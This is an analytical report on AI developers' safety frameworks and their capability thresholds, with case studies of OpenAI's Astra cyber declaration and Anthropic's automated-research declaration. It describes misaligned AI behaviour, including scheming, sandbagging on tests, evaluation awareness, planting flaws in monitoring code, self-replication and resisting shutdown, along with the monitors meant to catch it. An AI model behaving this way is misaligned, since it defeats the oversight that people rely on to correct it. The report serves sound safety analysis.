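# Risks that AI developers' safety frameworks leave uncovered, and what an AI judging only by their thresholds would miss

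## What a safety threshold is, and what it means for an AI to judge by thresholds alone

An AI developer's safety framework sets out which severe risks it tracks, how it tests its models for them, and what it will do when a model reaches a given limit. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published one by December 2025. The frameworks vary in length and strictness, but nine of the twelve are built around thresholds, which are levels of capability or use that call for stronger safeguards or a stop. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

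### The if-then rule

A threshold works as a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y, and it delays deployment or development if it needs time to put them in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post from February 2026, describes the company's original framework in the same terms. Part of the appeal is that people can agree to such a rule while disagreeing about when dangerous models will arrive. Someone who expects them next year can accept the rule because it would soon require safeguards, and even someone who thinks they will never arrive can accept it because it would then require little more than testing.

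The worry about biological weapons is that a model could stand in for an expert adviser and so let more people make them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets the threshold at AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training (such as an undergraduate science degree) to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. The company pairs that threshold with a set of protections called ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. They include classifiers, which are separate models that scan users' requests and the main model's answers, and payments to outsiders who find ways around these filters. They also include security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Theft matters because anyone who has the weights can train the model's refusals away.

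To settle whether a model had reached this threshold, a developer would have to give determined amateurs the model and some basic equipment, then see whether they produced and released a weapon more often than a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment. The Carnegie Endowment describes substitutes, from the most informative to the cheapest. Volunteers can attempt laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen. A human expert can play the part of a future model over chat, which shows where advice helps most. Most often, developers ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which are easier than the task developers are worried about.

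A model that does badly on the easy questions is unlikely to be much use to a weapon-maker, so the test can rule the danger out. A good score shows much less, since answering questions is not the same as guiding someone through months of laboratory work. The tests are therefore most useful while models are weak. By 2025, they were becoming less able to rule out danger in biology. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not exclude meaningful help to novices. The rule requiring safeguards took effect without proof that the models had the capability, and the companies still released the models.

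Under the rule, a developer is normally meant to add a safeguard when a model reaches the threshold. A developer that cannot do this is meant to stop, and in the Carnegie Endowment's version it should not even store the model. It would probably have to pause development earlier, at the first signs that a model was getting close to the threshold.

### From one company's policy to law

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic tried it out that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research centre GovAI, that the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework,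 comply with it, and explain how they define and assess their thresholds. The code of practice that accompanies the EU act calls for measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

While lawmakers were adopting the idea, the company that started it loosened its own version. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that language. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. Williams and Freund report a second reason: crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. In its public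 log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) adds that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, though this is much weaker than a duty to pause.

The newest proposals go beyond thresholds. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), gives only an early outline of a law that would, among other things, place outside evaluators inside AI companies and limit how fast AI systems improve AI.

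### An AI that judges by thresholds alone

Safety frameworks are instructions for companies, but an AI system could take one as its entire standard for whether AI development can safely continue. Such a threshold-anchored AI judges further development unsafe only if a model has met a threshold in its developer's framework. Until then, the AI has no grounds for objecting, whatever else it may have noticed. Even after a model meets a threshold, the AI may still conclude that work can continue, because the framework may require only safeguards.

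An AI that judges by thresholds alone is a thought experiment, and no developer is known to have built one. Developers' guidance for their models tends to rest on broader values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's guidance has five, including honesty and minimising harm. The nearest thing in practice may be a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) in which Claude reviews the company's own assessment of the risk from misaligned models, and people can read its comments.

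Still, there are decent reasons to want an AI that judges by thresholds alone. Anyone with the framework and the test results can predict its conclusions. People can also check them. If it calls for a pause, they can ask which threshold a model has met and look at the evidence, whereas an AI that reports a general sense of danger gives them much less to examine. Such an AI is also hard to sway, because a user's clever argument that all AI research must stop tonight, or that a worrying test result means nothing, does not change which thresholds a model has met. That matters for a system that talks to very large numbers of people, some of whom would be glad to see a competitor's work halted. Relying on thresholds also limits the damage if the AI itself has bad aims, because the freedom to declare things unsafe would give it influence.

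These advantages depend on thresholds being clear, and often they are not. Anthropic concedes in its current policy that it cannot say in detail beforehand which tests will decide whether a model has crossed one. In November 2026 the company told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had reported that its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out. But an AI that looked only at the released model would have reached a different answer from one that relied on the filing, so even judging by thresholds alone involves human judgment.

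When such an AI concludes that development should pause because conditions are unsafe, it has made a halt judgment. It reports this conclusion to people, who decide whether to pause. An AI that refuses its tasks or shuts down a training run on its own is not making a halt judgment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on development and deployment plans. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also presents pausing internal training and holding back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra as the company's choices. An internal advisory group may review the company's safety determinations, and a board committee may oversee them.

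Mistakes do less harm when an AI's judgment that work should halt is kept separate from the act of halting it. If the AI wrongly reports danger, people lose some time checking. If it wrongly halts a training run, it has overridden the people responsible for the run, and developers have good reason to count that among the dangers. So the argument for a more sensitive AI, one that would raise alarms a threshold check does not, concerns what the AI should tell people. A miss here is a hazard that calls for a halt judgment but that a threshold check does not flag.

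### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do when free to choose. The biological-weapons threshold concerns capability. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen meets the threshold even if it refuses every such request in ordinary use, because someone may get past the refusals or steal the weights.

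Other dangers come from a model's propensities, or how it tends to behave. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Scheming is when a misaligned model hides its aims or behaviour from the people overseeing it. Testing a model's knowledge of biology reveals almost nothing about either. Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may act differently as a result, can undermine tests of behaviour. It can affect capability tests too. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

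An if-then commitment can be triggered by a model's behaviour as well as by its capabilities. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a rule, written in 2020, under which deceptive or misaligned behaviour would itself trigger a pause, and argues that models have since done or nearly done what such a rule would have named. That rule is much more demanding than any developer's, and whether it has been triggered depends heavily on what counts as "misaligned", since a model that cheats on a coding task and a model that plots against its overseers might both qualify. Anthropic's current policy goes part of the way, with a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings that depends on a model's capacity for subterfuge and on how much access and trust people have given it. Evidence about how inclined the model is to misbehave is considered afterwards, as part of the argument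 that sabotage is unlikely.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. OpenAI distinguishes this stage from research, in which models run in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), and from release to outside users. Employees use an internally deployed model for practical work, so it may have access to the company's systems months before any customer sees it. A test just before public release would come too late to prevent harm that starts during internal deployment.

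### Four questions to put to each hazard

Thresholds can fail to catch a hazard in several ways. Four questions distinguish them, which matters because a missing threshold and a slow test need different fixes.

1. Does the framework name the hazard? METR's 2025 survey lists the threats that twelve frameworks cover, and harm from large numbers of AI agents interacting is not on the list. An AI that checks only named hazards would have nothing to look up.

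2. Does the hazard have a threshold? Before February 2026, as Williams and Freund note, Anthropic's framework had cyber operations under "active assessment" without making them a formal category. A model could have become steadily better at breaking into computers without crossing any line, because the framework had not drawn one.

3. Can tests show in time that a model has met the threshold? METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The review came out in November.

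4. Does meeting the threshold require a stop? On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out stronger safeguards, and the company still planned to release the model.

Every case below ends with answers to these four questions. If a hazard has no name, no threshold or no timely test in the framework, a threshold check finds nothing, which is a miss if the hazard warranted a halt judgment. If the framework provides only for safeguards, the check finds something, but a threshold-anchored AI may still see no reason for work to pause. The four answers cannot settle whether a hazard was grave enough to warrant a halt judgment.

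## What the published frameworks cover, and how they choose it

Reading a framework is enough to find out which hazards it names and whether it sets thresholds for them. These vary between companies, and also between two documents that OpenAI has published. OpenAI and Anthropic are useful to compare because each announced in 2026 that it had met one of its own thresholds.

### OpenAI's tracked and research categories

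The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two lists. Only the first, called tracked categories, has thresholds. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which means using AI to speed up AI research. These are also the most common thresholds in METR's survey, so OpenAI's choice is fairly typical of the industry.

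Each tracked category has a High and a Critical threshold. A model is High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it could open up an unprecedented kind of danger. In biology, a High model gives people with basic training enough help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, to make a known weapon. A Critical model could help an expert develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known pathogens or, once connected to laboratory equipment, could make a biological weapon from start to finish without human help.

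OpenAI starts with automated tests when deciding whether a model has reached one of these levels, and sets in advance the scores that would suggest the model has met a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, then weighs the scores with other evidence and can ask for slower work such as laboratory studies or outside testing. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people often find ways to make a model do more later.

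OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach its High threshold. For models that reach Critical, it also requires them during development, and its table of thresholds says that further development should halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards. An AI judging only by these thresholds would have grounds to conclude that development should halt at Critical, but only until OpenAI specified those safeguards. It would have no such grounds at High if the required safeguards were in place.

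OpenAI can also relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

OpenAI's second list consists of research categories, which have no thresholds:

- long-range autonomy, where a model carries out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction
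- sandbagging, where a model performs differently on safety tests than it would in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, where a model survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or planting weaknesses in safety code
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

OpenAI believes these capabilities could contribute to severe harm. Some need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and others matter mainly because they could weaken the protections against a danger the company tracks. OpenAI promises to develop tests for them, and its Safety Advisory Group reviews the findings.

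OpenAI's framework treats misalignment largely as a problem for safeguards once a model is capable enough in a tracked area. Suppose staff discover a model planting flaws in the code that monitors it. If the model has already reached High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must show that its safeguards would hold up despite this behaviour. If it has not reached High in any tracked category, the framework prescribes no particular response. For an AI that looks only at thresholds, whether the same sabotage has a fixed consequence therefore depends on how good the model is at something else.

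### The rewrite OpenAI promised

In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026 because most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical two weeks later, its announcement still linked to the framework from April 2025.

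OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by 18 November. That day it described several newer practices, including safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It also said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next.

Some of the new rules do not depend on the old thresholds. Constantin describes a monitoring system that samples every token (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on every model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol, whether or not the model has reached a threshold in biology, cybersecurity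 or self-improvement. An AI relying on the published thresholds would be using a document that its own developer considers out of date.

### The four rows of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and puts its thresholds in a table of four rows:

1. Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons: AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them.
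2. New kinds of chemical and biological weapons: AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop them.
3. Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: AI with enough access, trust and capacity for subterfuge that it could plausibly carry out sabotage and raise the odds of a later catastrophe.
4. Automated research: AI that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

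The threshold for new weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. With only the best AI models of 2023, the team would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model meets the threshold if it could replace that specialist throughout, from designing the agent to releasing it.

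Comparing models with a fixed past date captures their cumulative improvement. If Anthropic instead compared each model with the previous one, a long run of small improvements might never look significant, even if together they gave such a team everything it needed. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 has the same advantage.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists the protections it plans to adopt and, separately, what it thinks every leading developer should do. It does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. For new kinds of weapons, the company plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which even well-funded groups would be unlikely to get around a model's safeguards or steal the model.

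Anthropic must delay after a threshold is met only under certain competitive conditions, which apply to models that have crossed the automated-research threshold. If the company has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if its safety measures fall behind and there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similar argument. Neither duty applies if a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic is free to pause at other times, but a threshold-anchored AI could not treat that as a requirement. The AI would need information about other companies, as well as Anthropic's test results, to know whether the framework required a delay.

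The table has no row for cyberattacks, so a model with Astra's hacking ability might not meet any of Anthropic's thresholds, though it would be over OpenAI's highest. The ability could still count indirectly, since it may make a model more capable of the sabotage described in the third row. But that row also depends on how much people rely on the model and what they let it access. An AI applying Anthropic's policy would have no reason to object to hacking ability alone.

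The table may change again. Anthropic was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which draws on TechCrunch's coverage of a company filing.

### The risks that EU and Californian rules bring in

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, this one for regulators. OpenAI (2026) said it describes how the company complies with new legal requirements, including California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

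OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It uses three tiers for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, and the upper two match the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. The bigger difference is that harmful manipulation and loss of control are now separate categories.

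Loss of control means people cannot reliably direct, change or shut down a model. OpenAI includes cases in which a model acts on its own in a way that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This category also has three tiers, and a model in the middle tier can match a human expert on long, complex tasks and reliably avoid detection across a variety of tests. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and says they may change substantially.

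Harmful manipulation is a named category with no tiers. It covers influence operations, election interference and other organised attempts to distort public opinion. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing a model beforehand.

The legal document also has a lower bar for severe harm, which includes risks of a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage and injured nobody would meet the first definition but fall far short of the second.

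To handle the mismatch, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its policy and addresses legal definitions, such as the one in SB 53, in separate compliance documents.

An instruction to judge by "the developer's framework" would therefore be ambiguous at OpenAI. A model that could reliably hide from its overseers would not cross a threshold for that ability under the Preparedness Framework, but could reach a loss-of-control tier in the legal document. Somebody would have to tell the AI which document to use, or what to do when the two gave different results.

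Here is how the three documents treat eight hazards:

| Hazard | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (15 April 2025) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (28 May 2026) | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | Threshold | Absent |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold, within loss of control | Threshold |
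| Misalignment | Named without threshold | Threshold, but exploratory | Threshold |
| Persuasion | Absent; OpenAI removed it in this version | Named without threshold | Absent |
| Agents acting together | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Internal deployment | Named without threshold | Named without threshold | Part of the misalignment threshold |
| Gradual disempowerment | Absent | Absent | Absent |

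A threshold in this table may be hard to apply, and a framework may impose some duties even for a hazard that has no threshold. OpenAI, for instance, has no threshold for internal deployment, but it requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches High in cybersecurity. Anthropic considers internal use when deciding whether a misaligned model could do serious damage.

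None of the three documents covers multi-agent risk, meaning harm that arises from AI agents interacting and that testing one agent alone would not show. The closest is OpenAI's research category on undermining safeguards, which includes a model colluding with the models that oversee it. But many agents could cause harm together without any attempt to defeat oversight.

The way companies organise their testing may partly explain the gap. OpenAI applies its framework to a new model, to a major change in how people can use an existing one, or to an "agentic system" that substantially advances what AI can do. In each case staff report on that system's capabilities. They could test each agent correctly and still miss a danger that appeared only when hundreds of ordinary agents shared information.

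### How OpenAI decides what to track

OpenAI makes a capability a tracked category if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable way in which the capability could lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could be large enough to meet the framework's definition of severe harm.
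4. Net new: the harm was not already possible at the same scale, at the same cost and for the same people with the tools of, say, 2021 and without advanced AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or there would be no feasible way to put it right.

A risk that fails any one of the five criteria is left off the tracked list. Measurability is probably the most troublesome criterion, because a hazard can fail it just because scientists have not yet found a good test, even if it is very dangerous. OpenAI's announcement of the criteria, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes tracked categories as established areas with mature tests and continuing safeguards. Even a serious new hazard is unlikely to have either.

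Sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during testing, makes the difficulty worse because it can make other dangers look smaller, and a model's skill at it is hard to measure. OpenAI's answer is to look for tests that overcome sandbagging, or to assume a cautious upper limit for what the model could do. That partly protects the existing thresholds, but there is still no threshold for sandbagging.

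OpenAI defines severe harm in terms of deaths, grave injuries and economic losses, which leaves out some other kinds of harm. One is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. It could leave people with very little say over their lives while the economy grew and nobody died as a direct result. That might be among the worst outcomes imaginable, yet it would be hard to measure in deaths, injuries or economic losses.

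A slow harm can meet OpenAI's fifth criterion if it is irremediable. But a harm that builds over decades usually looks fixable for most of that time, because a government could still change the law or a company could still hire more people. By the time everyone agrees that the harm can't be fixed, and it therefore qualifies, a warning is no longer much use.

Under OpenAI's definition, a danger that existed before AI can still count as new. Propaganda is old, but AI could let people produce it far more cheaply, or enable people to produce it who could not before, and the definition counts such changes as new. On this criterion alone, persuasion could have stayed on the list. OpenAI said it removed persuasion because the category did not fit its criteria for severe harm.

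Developers have good reasons to be selective. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Each tracked category also needs its own tests, safeguards, and account of how harm could occur. If OpenAI had added a threshold for gradual disempowerment in April 2025, it is hard to see what test would have shown that a model had met it. Holding back a single model would also do little about a change driven by many companies and their customers. OpenAI similarly argues that persuasion calls mostly for action by society as a whole.

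These are sensible reasons for leaving a hazard out of a rule about when to release a model, but they do not show that the hazard is small. An AI that judged only by the thresholds would act as if they did, since it would raise no objection whether the hazard was small or large.

### How Anthropic chooses

Anthropic's policy has no comparable checklist. It covers only the catastrophic risks that Anthropic gives the highest priority. The term refers to the most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic describes the policy as not comprehensive, and deals with other concerns through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society.

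Gradual disempowerment could fit that description. If people permanently lost control of their governments and economies, that would almost certainly count as destabilising global systems. But none of the four rows covers it. The closest is the row on automated research, where Anthropic mentions "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", but a slow shift of power from people to machines would not obviously count as one.

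That row also shows that a hazard can have a threshold before anyone can test for it. Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples of fields where automation could be dangerous. For now it tests only AI research, because progress there is easier to assess and because faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other threats. A model that transformed weapons development first could meet the threshold's broad description without any of Anthropic's planned tests detecting it.

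In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgment than it would like. The company had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it could examine that risk without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

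### Changes to the lists

The lists also change as companies learn more, so the same model behaviour can trigger a response one year and not the next. Anthropic, for example, originally treated autonomous replication as a reason to strengthen safeguards automatically. In October 2024 it replaced that threshold with a checkpoint that called for more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, because it had concluded that replication at the original level did not warrant the stronger protections.

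OpenAI made a similar change six months later for a different reason. It had tracked "model autonomy" as a single category. In the 2025 version, it kept self-improvement as a tracked category and moved autonomous replication and long-range autonomy to the research list, because it had not worked out in enough detail how they could cause severe harm.

From April 2025, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a threshold specifically for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic thought it had set its earlier threshold too low, while OpenAI was unsure how to describe the danger. Either could be a fair reason for a change. But an AI using only the company's thresholds could not have told whether the danger had receded or the company had changed its mind about how to measure it.

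Companies can respond to hazards between revisions. Under OpenAI's incident plan, staff decide how serious a warning is, and warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months explaining how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess. The report must cover the hazards in the four rows, but the company can add others.

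Anthropic partly defends its choice of which risks to cover in its August 2026 report. Its argument about misalignment includes the claim that it has thought through the possible threats well enough, and it lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. People can challenge that argument by pointing to a threat Anthropic has overlooked.

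## Two thresholds that prompted action: cyber capability at OpenAI and automated research at Anthropic

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each declared that one of its thresholds had been met, and the two cases are a fair guide to what a threshold check can catch. OpenAI was judging one model's hacking skill, which it could test directly. Anthropic had the harder job of judging how fast its whole research programme was moving, and why.

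### Astra and the Critical threshold for cyberattacks

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, discover and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many hardened critical systems in real use. A zero-day exploit is a way to attack software through a flaw its makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system has extra protection. The second condition is that the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a broad goal.

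The first public warning about Astra was OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a statement published on 7 August. The night before, after a few days of test results, the company had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused internal work with the model wherever stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limited network access, were not yet in place. It also started monitoring Astra's reasoning whenever the model acted as an agent, including in training, so that staff could interrupt anything risky.

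OpenAI also held up training, though the threshold was only part of the reason. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards, so it is hard to know how much training OpenAI would have paused for the threshold alone.

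Meanwhile, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's earlier model Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days in the process. In expert-led assessments, it escaped the sandbox of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control.

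On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. This still took some judgment, because the first condition refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI's description of what Astra can do matches that condition, but the expert assessments it described involved one browser and one operating system.

### Why OpenAI could still release Astra

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model whether or not the company plans to release it, but does not forbid release. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI argued that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to go ahead.

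The safeguards are meant to stop criminals from using Astra to attack people, and to stop Astra from attacking anyone without permission. OpenAI tested the first with prompts designed to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for Sol. To test the second, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting security systems nearby, to see whether they would attack those instead. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also runs monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised.

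These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI's own tests. A refusal rate of 91.5% leaves about one attempt in twelve for the other safeguards to catch. The model might also have left the tempting targets alone because it recognised them as a test.

OpenAI began the release on 3 September with selected customers, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It had said it would first offer the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, then to more people working on defence. Ordinary users would face some false alarms. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the new checks could block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

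An AI judging only by thresholds might not have called for a halt at any point in these weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI had not established that Astra met the threshold, so an AI that took the rule literally would have had no grounds to object, even while the company was pausing work. OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, but by then the company had also specified its safeguards, and the framework calls for a halt only until it has done so. An AI that treated "cannot rule out" as sufficient grounds to object would have raised the alarm on 7 August, when the warning was most useful.

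### How Anthropic defines doubled progress

There are two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. According to Zinner, the company does not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is close to this. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, in which Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at double the usual rate, probably because of automation.

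Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. In its worked example, a developer in an ordinary year uses three times as much computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. A second ordinary year multiplies that by nine again. Doubling the rate therefore means an increase of about 9 × 9 = 81 times in a single year, rather than 2 × 9 = 18 times.

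In this example, AI would have to triple the pace of improvement in algorithms to double overall progress. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to make up the rest of the 81-fold gain, which would take three years at the ordinary pace (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait just as long for their experiments to run.

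The baseline is demanding too. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the best it has achieved without such help over at least three generations of models.

Finally, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic is watching for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do more of the work on the next ones. Plausibility is a fairly low standard of proof, which makes sense for a warning because nobody can rerun a year of research without AI to measure the difference.

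Under this condition, however, a company that doubled its rate of progress simply by buying far more chips would not meet the threshold. Its models would still reach dangerous levels sooner, and people would have less time to prepare.

### What Anthropic declared in November

In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Zinner recounts that METR, which had access to a private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. With the baseline from the policy's example, progress would increase about 76 times in a year, compared with 81 times for a factor of two, and probably nobody could measure it precisely enough to tell the two apart. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

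METR reviewed the August report as part of an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Its best guess, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

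These findings make the threshold look close, but the range for the first estimate runs from below two to above it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see its unredacted version.

Outsiders cannot fully check the estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other developers speed up. The estimate also relies on models that Anthropic has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating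 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, points out that with only the public models, one could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old pace. An AI judging only by the frameworks' thresholds, without access to internal results, could easily have missed the change.

Anthropic made its declaration in its prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Zinner traces how the text changed. In the 2 November version, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, relying partly on forecasts, and removed a line stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

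Because the rule covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes, the company could act before it had proof. This matters because benchmark scores rise only after researchers have done the work that raises them. According to Webull, Anthropic also said in August that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer registered improvements. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result, and the company did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much faster it expected progress to become.

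### What followed the declaration

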